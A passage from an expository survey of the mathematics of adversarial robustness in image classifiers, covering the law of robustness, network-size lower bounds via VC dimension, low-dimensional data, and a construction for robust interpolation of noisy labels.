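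Weights with unlimited precision give infinitely many functions, so Bubeck and Sellke replace the parameter space with a finite grid. If the parameter space has diameter M, and moving the parameters by a distance r changes the output by at most J·r, then (1 + 60MJ/γ)^P grid points are enough for every network to be close to one on the grid. So ln N is P times a logarithm, and the logarithm stays small if M and J grow at most polynomially with n and d. Since ln N must be at least of order nd/L², it follows that L ≥ √(nd/P), up to constants and logarithms.

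Real labels are not pure coin flips. They consist of a predictable part g(x), the mean label at x, and noise z. The proof shows that a network with training error below v − γ must be correlated with the noise:

(1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ)·zᵢ ≥ γ/4.

For a fixed f, isoperimetry makes f(xᵢ) equal to a constant plus a fluctuation of about L/√d. The constant contributes little because the noise averages out. The fluctuations contribute about L·√v/√(nd), and choosing the best of about e^P functions multiplies this by about √P. The result reaches γ only if L is at least of order (γ/√v)·√(nd/P).

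The inputs may also come from several clusters, provided that each cluster satisfies isoperimetry and the number of clusters is small compared with nγ². The function can then have a different mean on each cluster, which allows for classes that are separated from each other.

The constants in this general version are much worse than in the coin-flip case. With v = 0.36, an exact fit, c = 1 and 307,400 weights of 32 bits, the theorem for finite classes guarantees only L ≥ 0.017, although any function that reaches both +1 and −1 on the unit sphere has L ≥ 1. The general law therefore shows how smoothness scales with n, d and P, but it gives no useful number for a data set like CIFAR-10.

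### Label noise and the size of the weights

The law fails without noise because the class might contain a smooth function that gives every label correctly, and then more data would not require a steeper fit. Yang and colleagues built such a function from class distances, and its Lipschitz constant is 1/ε for any n. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited data sets is inaccurate or mislabelled. Random flips at that rate in a two-class problem would give v ≈ 0.13, so the factor √v for an exact fit would be about 0.36.

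The law also does not apply to a network if it stops training when its training error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke see support for this in the early-stopping experiments of Rice and colleagues, although those experiments did not measure label noise or Lipschitz constants.

The limit on the weights is necessary too, because a single real number can encode an unlimited amount of information. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter, which can be as large as 2^(2^d), a 309-digit number when d = 10. The network fits at least three quarters of n random labels, for n up to 2^d/100, with a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2). If the law held here, the constant would have to grow exponentially with d. The construction uses a specially designed activation function, and Bubeck and Sellke leave open whether ReLU networks can do the same.

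For a network with D layers and weights of at most polynomial size, the bound becomes √(nd/(DP)). The dependence on depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' norms, which is an upper bound on L, is also at most polynomial. Shared weights count only once, so the law covers convolutional networks. If at most s weights are nonzero, s times a logarithmic factor replaces P.

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

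Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. Robust test accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached 95% at about 3 × 10⁶. With the pixel count as d, the law gives nd ≈ 4.7 × 10⁷ parameters. But images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. A simpler rule, one parameter per training image, gives 6 × 10⁴, which is further from the observed range.

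They applied the same reasoning to ImageNet, which has 1.4 × 10⁷ images and about 2 × 10⁵ values per image, and predicted that good robust networks need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. They suggested that the robustly trained ImageNet networks of the time, which had 10⁸ to 10⁹ parameters, might simply have been too small.

This prediction depends heavily on the effective dimension, which they took to be about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. They also cite a published estimate of about 40, which would give only 5.6 × 10⁸ parameters, well within the size of existing networks. They doubt that such estimates fit their setting, because a curved surface of small radius behaves as if it had a higher dimension. They call the comparison highly speculative. It also treats ordinary test error as the noise level, applies an ℓ2 law to ℓ∞ attacks, and assumes that low robust test error implies a small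 Lipschitz constant.

### Data without isoperimetry

Nobody knows whether real images satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues instead assumed only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, in any norm. On such a set, a function with Lipschitz constant L can vary by up to 2L, so its typical fluctuation may be of order L instead of L/√d. The rest of the proof gives a lower bound on L of order γ·√(n/P), without the factor √d.

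For the network with 307,400 parameters, √(n/P) is 0.4, so the bound does not constrain over-parameterised networks. Wu and colleagues conclude that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, and point out that networks with 10⁶ parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10. However, a weaker lower bound does not show that a smaller network can achieve a smooth fit.

They also call their bound tight, based on earlier two-layer networks with a Lipschitz constant of √(n/k). In that work k is the number of units, and each unit has about d weights, so √(n/k) is the same as √(nd/P). For data that satisfy isoperimetry, a network with a constant of only √(n/P) would contradict Bubeck and Sellke's theorem.

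Their second bound holds for any function, whatever its number of parameters or the size of its weights. For d ≥ 3, fitting below the noise level requires a Lipschitz constant L of at least order γ·n^(1/d), because n points in a ball cannot all be much more than n^(−1/d) apart, and noise gives some close neighbours different labels. The proof compares training and test error. No function has a test error below v, so a training error of v − γ implies a gap of at least γ, while functions with Lipschitz constant L have a gap of at most order L·n^(−1/d).

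For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004. Even with an effective dimension of 10, it is only 2.9, and the theorem divides it by at least 768 to get its bound. In ten dimensions, the bound could exceed 1 only with more than 10²⁸ training points.

Wu and colleagues describe the growth with n as a curse of big data, but this growth occurs only for functions that fit the noise, so it does not show that more data raises robust test error. They also proved that for some distributions, any learning method that returns functions with a Lipschitz constant of order one needs a number of examples exponential in d to reach a low test error.

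### Classification losses and stable classifiers

The law also holds for losses that are more common in classification than squared error. Bubeck and Sellke extended their argument to any bounded loss that changes by no more than the score does. The loss max{0, 1 − y·f(x)} qualifies if scores stay between −1 and 1. If the more probable label has probability 0.9, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.2. A network with zero training loss is 0.2 below that, so L must again be at least of order 0.2·√(nd/P).

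*Does Order Matter* (Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Das, Batra and Srivastava (2025) extended the law to a broad family of Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence is a loss of the form φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)·(y − f) for a convex function φ. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives the squared error, and other choices give common classification losses such as cross-entropy.

All these versions limit the Lipschitz constant of the score, which says little about the predicted labels. Multiplying the score by 100 multiplies L by 100 and changes no label. For this reason, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, measure a classifier by its class stability S, the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different predicted label. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

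- The inputs come from a bounded, path-connected set and satisfy isoperimetry with constant c.
- The class contains finitely many classifiers, and P = ln N is at least n.
- For each classifier, the set of inputs labelled +1 is closed.
- The lowest clean test error in the class, R*, is at least γ, and n is large compared with 1/γ².

With high probability, every classifier with a clean training error of at most R* − γ then satisfies

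S < max{ (3K/γ)·√(cP/(nd)), √((8c/d)·ln(6K/γ)) },

where K is an unspecified constant. The second term is small in high dimensions, so keeping S of order one while fitting the noise takes on the order of nd parameters. Since P here stands for ln N, a network with 32-bit weights has a value about 22 times its number of weights.

A second theorem allows infinitely many classifiers if the score depends smoothly on both the input and the weights. It limits the average of |f(x)|/L, which is never larger than S. This conclusion is weaker because inputs can be far from the decision boundary on average even when this ratio is low.

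Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and 128 to 2,048 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, until they fitted at least 99% of the training labels. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. To estimate S, they attacked each input with perturbations of increasing radius until the predicted label changed. Stability rose with width, followed the trend of test accuracy and eventually levelled off. The sizes of the weights did not follow test accuracy in the same way. Networks whose units jump between two values showed the same rise in stability on MNIST.

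The experiments support the general trend, but they don't test the nd threshold. The largest eight-layer network for CIFAR-10 has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd. An attack can also miss a nearby point with a different label, which makes S look larger than it is.

### From the Lipschitz constant to robust test error

The law concerns training error and smoothness, not the robust test error in the puzzle from the first section. Bubeck and Sellke describe the relation between the law and that puzzle as an open problem.

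A fit with y·f(x) = 1 at every training point and L below 1/δ has zero robust training error, but the guarantee covers a new input only if its own score has the right sign and a size above Lδ. Under isoperimetry, Bubeck and Sellke's bound on the difference between training and test loss extends the guarantee to most new inputs, provided that the network is small. Take a loss that is 1 when y·f(x) is at most Lδ and falls linearly to 0 at y·f(x) = 1. Its expected value is at least the robust test error, and it is zero on the training set. Robust test error is then at most of order

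(L/(1 − Lδ))·√(P/(nd)),

up to logarithms and a term of order 1/√n. This is small when P is far below nd/L². The law excludes such networks if the labels are noisy, so the guarantee applies mainly to data with almost no noise.

A large Lipschitz constant, however, may do almost no harm. Suppose every input has the true label +1, but one training point is mislabelled −1. A function that equals +1 everywhere except in a narrow spike of radius r, where it drops to −1 at the mislabelled point, has L = 2/r, which is 2,000 for r = 0.001. Yet robust errors occur only for inputs within about δ of that point, and such inputs may be extremely rare.

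Mandal and colleagues set out to solve the open problem. They measure robust error by the worst squared error within δ. A network with clean training error v − γ has a robust training error of at most (√(v − γ) + Lδ)², and its robust test error is at least v. The robust generalisation gap is therefore at least

γ − 2Lδ·√(v − γ) − L²δ².

For an exact fit with v = 0.36, the bound is 0.36 − L²δ², which is positive only if Lδ is below 0.6. The bound falls as L grows, so we cannot use it to show that steep networks have a large gap. At δ = 0, it equals the amount of ordinary overfitting.

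They also proved an upper bound on the gap. The largest and smallest values of f within δ of x are functions of x with Lipschitz constant at most L, so allowing perturbations at most doubles the relevant measure of complexity. The gap is then at most of order L·n^(−1/d), apart from sampling error. Together, the two bounds give Wu and colleagues' n^(1/d) when δ is at most of order n^(−1/d). For a fixed δ and growing n, they give only a lower bound of order 1/δ on L, which is weaker than Wu and colleagues' bound for the same networks.

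Mandal and colleagues trained convolutional networks with about 25,000 to 2.4 million parameters (P) on 1,000 to 10,000 MNIST images (n). They estimated L as the steepest slope between any two training images and found that it grew like n^0.16·P^0.03. They concluded that this growth is closer to n^(1/d), which is n^0.1 for an effective dimension of 10, than to √(nd/P).

This measurement cannot distinguish between the two laws. Both are lower bounds, so a network may be steeper than either requires. The slope between two fitted images depends mostly on how close together they are. If the outputs are near +1 and −1, the steepest such slope is about 2 divided by the smallest distance between differently labelled images, whatever the size of the network. The experiment also used cross-entropy instead of squared error and did not measure robust test error.

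Class stability gives a more direct link than the Lipschitz constant. Every input less than δ from the decision boundary counts as a robust error, whatever its label. If the average distance to the boundary is S, Markov's inequality implies that at most a share S/δ of inputs can be δ or more away. Hence

R(f, δ) ≥ 1 − S/δ.

With S = 0.045 and δ = 0.1, robust test error is at least 55%. Together with the theorem of von Berg and colleagues, this means a classifier fitting noisy labels has a high robust test error if P is far below ndδ² and δ is well above 1/√d. The result requires isoperimetry and depends on the unknown constant K. It does not guarantee that larger networks are robust, since the average distance from inputs to the classifier's boundary can be large even if half of the inputs lie right next to it.

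## How large a network must be for low robust test error

A robust interpolator has to label only the neighbourhoods of n training points correctly. For low robust test error, a network must correctly label the neighbourhood of nearly every input that can occur. In the worst case, the number of parameters this takes grows exponentially with the input dimension d. Li and colleagues proved that the growth can be exponential even when a linear classifier makes no errors on clean inputs.

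Distances are in the ℓ∞ norm unless ℓ2 is specified. Labels contain no noise, and inputs lie in the cube [0,1]^d both before and after perturbation. The numerical examples omit constants, which can grow exponentially with d in the upper bounds.

### A robust classifier made from distances

Let D₊(x) and D₋(x) again be the distances from x to the nearest positive and the nearest negative input, with the classes at least 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues divided the difference D₋ − D₊ by 2ε. Li and colleagues divide it by the sum of the two distances instead:

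f*(x) = (D₋(x) − D₊(x)) / (D₋(x) + D₊(x)).

This function is +1 on the positive class, −1 on the negative class and between −1 and +1 elsewhere. Its denominator is at least 2ε everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/ε.

If the opponent moves a positive input by at most δ, then D₊ is at most δ, so

f* = 1 − 2D₊/(D₋ + D₊) ≥ 1 − 2δ/(2ε) = 1 − ρ.

Similarly, f* is at most −(1 − ρ) near a negative input. A network therefore has zero robust test error if its output differs from f* by less than 1 − ρ at every point of the cube. With the separation that Yang and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10, ρ is 0.29, so any approximation error below 0.71 is small enough. Even this crude approximation requires an enormous network when d is large.

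### Approximating the classifier with a network

The standard method stores the value of f* at every point of a regular grid and interpolates between these values. Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, describes a network that does this with one small block of units per grid point. Each block computes a spike that is 1 at its grid point and falls to zero at the neighbouring ones. The network multiplies each spike by the value stored for its grid point and adds the results.

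At any x, the output is a weighted average of the values of f* at grid points no farther away than the grid spacing s. Since f* has Lipschitz constant 1/ε, the error is at most s/ε, which is below 1 − ρ if s is less than (1 − ρ)ε = ε − δ. The grid then has about (1/(ε − δ))^d points. This gives the upper bound of Li and colleagues, that a network with on the order of ((1 − ρ)ε)^(−d) parameters has zero robust test error. For CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.106 and δ = 0.031, the bound is about 10^3456 parameters.

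Li and colleagues give the same formula for the ℓ2 norm, but their proof covers only ℓ∞. In ℓ2, a grid cell's diagonal is √d times its side length, so this construction needs about (√d/(ε − δ))^d grid points.

Much deeper networks can halve the exponent in the parameter count. Yarotsky starts from a coarse grid and then corrects the remaining error in each patch, using a single weight whose digits encode the shape of the correction. The approximation error falls as P^(−2/d) rather than P^(−1/d), so the network needs on the order of (1/(ε − δ))^(d/2) parameters, with a constant that depends on d. These networks have a fixed width of 2d + 10, or 6,154 units for CIFAR-10, and their depth grows in proportion to P. He also proved that no ReLU architecture achieves a better exponent for all Lipschitz functions. For functions that are Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU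 Networks in terms of Width and Depth* (2021) removes a logarithmic gap and makes the factor √d explicit.

### Separated classes with no other structure

A similar lower bound holds if the classes are separated but otherwise arbitrary. For ε = 0.1, any two of the 6^d inputs whose coordinates each equal 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 are at least 0.2 apart, so every labelling of them satisfies the separation condition.

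If networks with P parameters can classify every pair of separated classes, they can label this grid in every possible way. Their VC dimension is then at least the number of grid points, which is at least of order (1/(2ε))^d. Since the VC dimension is at most of order P² up to a logarithm, Li and colleagues conclude that P is at least of order

(2ε)^(−d/2) / √(d·log(1/(2ε))).

For ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, this is about 10^1072. The technique comes from function approximation. Yarotsky used it in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) to prove that approximating every function of Sobolev smoothness α to within η takes at least on the order of η^(−d/(2α)) weights.

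This argument shows that even without an adversary, reaching zero error can require a network of exponential size. Yet practical networks do well on clean CIFAR-10 test images, so real image classes must have more structure than separation alone. A useful lower bound on robust error must therefore assume data that are easy to classify without an adversary.

### Points on either side of a hyperplane

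In the two-dimensional case, five points start on a horizontal line at height ½ in a square of side 1, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 from the left edge. Each point then moves up or down by 0.04, in any pattern. The raised points are labelled +1 and the lowered ones −1. Neighbouring points are 0.2 apart, so ε = 0.1.

The horizontal line separates the classes without error, but if δ = 0.05, the opponent can push every point across it, so this classifier has 100% robust error. A robust boundary has to run below every raised point and above every lowered one. The classifier must also give each marked position on the line the label of the point that started there, because the opponent can move the point back. The boundary therefore has to cross the line between any two neighbours with different labels. Five points require at most four crossings, which a small network can produce.

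In d dimensions, Li and colleagues place the grid on the hyperplane where the last coordinate is ½. Each of the other d − 1 coordinates takes K = ⌊1/(2ε)⌋ values, which gives G = K^(d−1) grid points. For ε = 0.1, K is 5, so the grid has 25 points in 3 dimensions, about 9.8 million in 11 and about 10^2147 in 3,072.

They then move each grid point up or down along the last coordinate and label it by the direction of the move. Points that started at different grid positions remain at least 2ε apart, and the hyperplane still separates the classes. A network that classifies a moved point robustly must give the original grid point the same label. A network with zero robust error therefore reproduces the whole pattern of labels on the hyperplane, and there are 2^G possible patterns.

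The shift can have any size up to δ, however small. The same bound on network size therefore holds for every δ between 0 and ε, although the hard data depend on δ. Reducing the perturbation radius does not weaken the worst case as long as the data may lie correspondingly closer to the hyperplane.

### Allowing some robust errors

If the network must classify every point correctly for every pattern, the VC dimension of the class is at least G, which nearly completes the argument. Li and colleagues also cover networks that misclassify a tenth of the points under attack, using a counting argument.

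An example with ten grid points shows how the counting works. There are 2^10 = 1,024 patterns of labels, and for each one some network gets at least nine points right. Nine points contain 126 groups of five, so each pattern gives at least 126 correctly labelled groups. The same labelled group can come from at most 2^5 = 32 patterns, because the other five points can have any labels. There are therefore at least 1,024 × 126/32 = 4,032 distinct labelled groups. Ten points have only 252 groups of five, and 4,032/252 = 16, so the networks must be able to label at least one group in 16 or more ways.

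Sauer's lemma limits the number of ways a class of VC dimension v can label a set of points. For five points, the limit is 6 labellings if v = 1 and 16 if v = 2. The class in the example produces more than 6, so v is at least 2.

For large G, the same count gives a set of V = G/2 points that the networks can label in at least 1.6^V ways. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension v no larger than V can label V points in at most (eV/v)^v ways. If v were V/10, this bound would be about 1.39^V, which is less than 1.6^V, so the VC dimension must be more than V/10, or G/20. Allowing 10% robust error therefore reduces the required VC dimension by a factor of at most 20, and the requirement is still exponential in d when G is.

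### Why the exponent is (d − 1)/6

The usual bounds on VC dimension apply to one architecture with adjustable weights, but different patterns might need networks with different numbers of layers and units. Li and colleagues therefore build one network that contains all the others. A network with M parameters has at most about M layers of at most M units each. A fully connected network of that depth and width has about M³ parameters, and it can compute the same function as any of the smaller networks when its unused weights are set to zero.

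The VC dimension of this larger network is at most of order (M³)² = M⁶, apart from logarithms. It must also be at least G/20, so M is at least of order

G^(1/6) = K^((d−1)/6), or about (2ε)^(−(d−1)/6).

For ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, this is 5^511.8, or about 10^358.

The divisor of six in the exponent comes from the proof method, and a tighter VC bound reduces it. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) cites a bound that takes depth into account. For a network with M layers of M units, this bound is of order M⁴ up to a logarithmic factor, so the exponent becomes (d − 1)/4.

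One can also count the possible wirings directly. Each of the M weights joins two of at most about 2M units, so there are at most about (2M)^(2M) wirings. The choice of wiring adds only a term of order M·ln M to the logarithm of the number of labellings, while the adjustable weights contribute a term of order M². With this count, the exponent rises to (d − 1)/2, ignoring logarithmic factors.

All these bounds allow weights of unlimited precision. If the weights are stored in S bits in total, the class contains at most 2^S classifiers. Each classifier agrees with at most 2^(0.47G) patterns on at least 90% of the grid, so matching all 2^G patterns this well takes at least 0.53·G bits. At 32 bits per weight, a single fixed architecture needs at least G/61 weights.

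| Counting method | Exponent of 1/(2ε) | Parameters at ε = 0.1, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| One large network, VC dimension from parameters alone | (d − 1)/6 | 10^358 |
| One large network, VC dimension from width and depth | (d − 1)/4 | 10^537 |
| Each wiring counted separately | (d − 1)/2 | 10^1073 |
| One architecture with 32-bit weights | d − 1 | 10^2145 |

### What the bound implies for natural images

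Li and colleagues prove that, for every network size below the bound, there is a pattern on which all networks of that size have robust test error above 10% if every grid point is equally likely. The theorem also covers other distributions, provided every point has at least μ times its probability under the uniform distribution, but the guaranteed minimum error then shrinks in proportion to μ.

Most patterns in this family are also hard. If the VC dimension is at most G/20, the networks can label the grid in at most about 2^(0.29G) ways. Each labelling is good enough for at most 2^(0.47G) patterns, so together they cover at most 2^(0.76G) of the 2^G patterns. *Networks with Finite VC Dimension* (2025) similarly concludes that, on a large domain, networks with finite VC dimension cannot closely approximate most functions.

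However, natural images are not random members of this family. If the hard data were CIFAR-10 pictures, 3,071 of the colour values would each take one of five levels, and every combination would occur. The label would depend only on whether the one remaining colour value was slightly above or below one half. Once the opponent had reset that value, the label could be recovered only by looking up the pattern of the other 3,071. In a photograph of a cat, thousands of colour values carry evidence about the label, and changing each by 8/255 leaves most of that evidence intact.

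So no one has proved that robustly classifying CIFAR-10 takes 10^358 parameters, or even that it takes more parameters than existing networks have. Proving the conjecture of Li and colleagues that limited network size explains poor robust accuracy would require a lower bound for a family of data that has been shown to include natural images.

### The same data also defeat learning from examples

Even a large enough network would have high robust test error if its training set had the usual size. Suppose coin flips determine the pattern of ups and downs. Once the opponent moves a test point back onto the hyperplane, nothing in the input reveals its label. A learner that has not seen that grid position can only guess, and is wrong half the time. With 50,000 training points and 10^2147 grid positions, the average robust test error is almost exactly 50%, whatever the size of the network.

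Li and colleagues show that, without an adversary, on the order of d/β² examples are enough for an efficient algorithm to find a linear classifier with clean test error at most β. For d = 3,072 and β = 0.1, that is about 300,000 examples.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves more generally that robust learning can require a number of examples exponential in d, and that exponentially many are always enough if the classes are separated. The upper bound uses the nearest-neighbour rule. If some training point lies within ε of a test point, the two have the same label, and a perturbation of at most ε/2 cannot bring the test point closer to the other class than to that training point. The cube divides into (1/ε)^d cells of side ε, so on the order of (1/ε)^d examples are enough to put a training point near most test points. For separation measured in ℓ2, the paper's bound rises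 to order c^d·d^(d/2) for some constant c, with the same extra factor of √d per dimension as in the grid construction.

Network size and data requirements are connected for clean error too. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, studied networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1. If W₀ units are enough to classify a distribution perfectly with a fixed margin, then every network of width at least of order W₀ that minimises the training loss has high test accuracy when n is at least of order W₀², ignoring factors that depend on d. They also constructed distributions that need W₀ units and on which every such network generalises poorly if n is below order W₀. When W₀ is exponentially large for these distributions, the networks therefore need exponentially many examples to generalise well.

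### A small network can reproduce the failure

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the networks had low clean test error and low robust training error but high robust test error. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, showed that a network of only moderate size can produce this combination. They start from a non-robust classifier that has low clean test error and size polynomial in d. They then change its output only inside the δ-neighbourhood of each training point, where the new network gives that point's label.

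The resulting network fits the training set robustly and classifies new clean inputs as well as the original network. It usually fails on new inputs under attack, because they seldom lie near a training point. The construction adds on the order of nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the upper bound of Li and colleagues for fitting the training set robustly. A network of that size could therefore look successful during adversarial training without having learned anything that makes it robust on new inputs.

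Li and Li also state an exponential lower bound on the network size needed for low robust test error when the data have a clean classifier of polynomial size. They present this as a generalisation from linearly separable data, but they prove only that some such distribution is hard. The linearly separable data already provide such a distribution, because a linear classifier is a small clean classifier.

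### Models other than ReLU networks

The argument uses only one property of the network, its VC dimension, so Li and colleagues extend it to any family of models whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. If that polynomial has degree a, P must be at least of order G^(1/a), which is still exponential in d. The extension covers networks with sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and networks whose units compute piecewise polynomials.

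Some models with very few parameters have infinite VC dimension. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) gives the example of the family cos(ax), with the single parameter a. For certain sets of points of any size, the sign of cos(ax) can match any labelling if a is chosen suitably. But the family is useless for approximating general functions, so infinite VC dimension alone does not make a model suitable for robust classification.

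In *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026) constructed networks that escape the parameter bound. These networks can approximate any continuous function on the cube to any accuracy with d + 1 hidden units and 3d + 3 parameters. For d ≥ 2, fewer hidden units are not enough, at any depth and with any locally integrable activation function.

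The d units in the first hidden layer round the coordinates down to identify a cell of the cube, as in Kim and colleagues' network for small balls. The single unit in the second layer has a specially designed activation function that reads this cell's value from one very large stored integer.

Applied to f*, this gives a classifier with zero robust test error and only 9,219 parameters for images the size of CIFAR-10's, but the integer it stores is enormous. With ε = 0.106 and δ = 0.031, the construction has 28 values per coordinate, and the integer takes about 10^4446 bits. Cheng and colleagues proved that approximating all Lipschitz functions to within η requires on the order of η^(−d) bits of storage. For the hyperplane data, the earlier count of 0.53·G bits applies to every model, whatever its VC dimension.

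### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Natural images probably occupy a small part of the cube. Researchers often assume that the images lie on or near a manifold of dimension k, a possibly curved surface on which k numbers specify a position locally. Li and colleagues cite evidence that about ten numbers are enough to describe an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels.

For such data they proved an upper bound on network size of order

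(√d/(ε − δ))^m, with m of order k·log d.

The network covers the manifold with small patches and projects each patch at random onto m dimensions. Distances within a patch shrink by nearly the same factor, so the classifier f* becomes a function of m variables with Lipschitz constant of order √d/ε. The network approximates this function on a grid in m dimensions. It then checks which patch centres are close to the input and blends the approximations for the patches, using weights that add up to 1. The proof assumes that these weights have a simple form and that the manifold does not bend too sharply. Applying an earlier method directly would have given a network size exponential in k².

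For MNIST, ε − δ is 0.27. With k = 10 and m = k·ln d ≈ 67, the formula gives about 10^134 parameters, while the bound for the whole cube gives about 10^448. Li and colleagues summarise their result as exp(O(k)), but for fixed ε and ρ the exponent is of order k·(log d)², so it still grows with the number of pixels, d.

The upper bound also applies only when the opponent moves inputs to other points on the manifold. In practice, an opponent can change pixels in ways that don't occur in natural images. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that networks trained on data in a linear subspace can have adversarial examples in directions perpendicular to it.

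This does not rule out a small robust network when the subspace is flat. A first layer that projects onto the subspace removes any perpendicular change and never increases a perturbation's ℓ2 norm. For a curved manifold, the network would have to compute something like the nearest point on the surface, and the upper bound does not include the additional network size this would require.

### When the manifold lower bound applies

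Li and colleagues also give a lower bound for k-dimensional manifolds with non-negative Ricci curvature, a class that includes flat surfaces and spheres. Their formula is

P ≥ order of (2ε·√(d/k))^(−k/2).

The proof places as many points as possible on the manifold, with every two at least 2ε apart, and labels them arbitrarily. The factor √d appears because the proof uses straight-line (ℓ2) distances, and two points that are 2ε·√d apart in ℓ2 are at least 2ε apart in ℓ∞.

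The formula exceeds 1 only if 2ε·√(d/k) is below 1, which means that k must be larger than (2ε)²·d. The separations measured by Yang and colleagues give the following thresholds:

| Data set | 2ε | d | Smallest k for which the formula exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 784 | 426 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 3,072 | 139 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 3,072 | 28 |

With an intrinsic dimension of about ten, MNIST is far below its threshold. For CIFAR-10, the formula reaches a billion parameters only when k is about 206. For SVHN, it gives about 50 parameters at k = 40 and about 150,000 at k = 60. These figures are overestimates, because the proof also leaves out a factor that shrinks exponentially with k.

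The theorem also needs a lower limit on the volume of the manifold, which it leaves out. A sphere of radius less than ε meets the stated conditions, but no two of its points are 2ε apart, so it cannot contain two classes separated by that distance. The proof uses only the labels of unperturbed points, so it bounds the network size needed for clean accuracy and does not show that robustness requires a larger network.

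Applying the hyperplane construction to a flat surface avoids these problems. If k of the coordinates vary and the others are fixed, a grid in the varying coordinates has K^(k−1) points, whatever the value of d, and a linear classifier still has no clean error. For ε = 0.1, the exponent (k − 1)/6 gives a bound above 10⁸ parameters once k reaches 70. The improved exponent (k − 1)/2 does so at k = 24, but gives only about 1,400 parameters at k = 10. The worst case on such a surface could therefore be an obstacle for practical networks if natural images have an intrinsic dimension of several dozen, but not if it is around ten.

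### Clustered data and small robust networks

Data can occupy a small part of the input space because they are low-dimensional or because they are clustered. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) cites a proof that a robust classifier can exist only if the data concentrate in such a small part. For some clustered data, a small robust network also exists. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) studies clusters at ℓ2 distances of order √d from one another and shows that some networks classify new data correctly and withstand perturbations of order √d, the largest order possible.

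A simplified case shows why so few parameters are enough. Suppose there are m clusters, each so tight that it is almost a single point, with centres μ₁, …, μ_m that are perpendicular to one another and have length √d. If cluster j has label y_j, take

f(x) = Σⱼ y_j · max{0, μ_j·x − d/2}.

At the centre of cluster j, the product μ_j·x is d and the other products are 0. A perturbation of ℓ2 length r changes each product by at most r√d. If r is below √d/2, only the correct unit is active and the label does not change. The centres are √(2d) apart, so this network is robust for ρ up to about 0.71.

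The network needs one unit per cluster. For 100 clusters of pictures in CIFAR-10's format, that is 307,400 parameters, the same number as in the small network from the first section. This is enough for any of the 2^100 possible labellings of the clusters, and the number doesn't grow if each cluster contains more pictures and d stays fixed. In the hyperplane data, by contrast, every grid point is its own cluster, and the number of clusters grows exponentially with d.

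## Building a network that fits noisy data and stays robust

A small robust network can classify tightly clustered data when every label is right. Real training sets contain some wrong labels, and a robust interpolator must output each wrong label throughout a neighbourhood of its training point. Shi and colleagues constructed a ReLU network that does this and still gives the more probable label almost everywhere else. They argue that the network does not need exponentially many parameters if the probability of each label varies smoothly enough with the input.

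The construction starts from a "teacher", a network that approximates the mean label. It then places a box around every training point, and inside each box the new network outputs that point's training label instead of the teacher's output.

Distances are in the ℓ∞ norm. The mean label at x is g(x) = 2·Pr[y = +1 | x] − 1, which lies between −1 and +1, and its sign is the Bayes classifier.

### What the theorem assumes

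Shi and colleagues make five assumptions:

- The inputs come from a set X inside the cube [0,1]^d, and their density on X lies between two positive constants, as a uniform density does.
- Inputs with different Bayes labels are at least 2δ apart.
- The mean label g has Hölder smoothness α, where α is a whole number. This means that its derivatives up to order α are bounded.
- The probability of the label +1 differs from ½ by more than the confidence margin ζ at every point of X, so |g| is larger than 2ζ there.
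- The perturbation radius δ is less than a third of the sample spacing q.

The density assumption affects only the error bound, not the network's fit or size. The assumption excludes data on a lower-dimensional surface, where the density is infinite.

The second assumption means that X cannot be the whole cube, since every point of X belongs to one of the two classes and there must be a gap between them. Shi and colleagues also let the opponent move an input only to other points of X. Their proof needs this restriction because g passes through zero in the gap, so the teacher may give either label there. An opponent who could push an input into the gap might change its predicted label.

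The condition on q requires any two training inputs to be more than 6δ apart, whatever their classes. For δ = 8/255, 6δ is 0.188. CIFAR-10 images of different classes satisfy this, since they are at least 0.212 apart, but one pair of near-duplicates with the same label would violate it. The condition needs a lower bound on q, but Shi and colleagues argue that it is realistic by citing an upper bound, n^(−1/d), which is nearly 1 for CIFAR-10.

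The difference is large in low dimensions. Among 50,000 uniformly random points in ten dimensions, the closest two are typically about 0.06 apart, so q ≈ 0.03 and δ can be at most about 0.01, whereas a third of n^(−1/d) is 0.11. Fitting the training set alone requires only δ < q. The stricter condition also keeps boxes of twice the radius from overlapping, which simplifies the error calculation.

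### A box around each training point

The boxes are made from a trapezoid function of one variable:

T(v) = [σ(v + δ + τ) − σ(v + δ) − σ(v − δ) + σ(v − δ − τ)] / τ, with σ(t) = max{0, t}.

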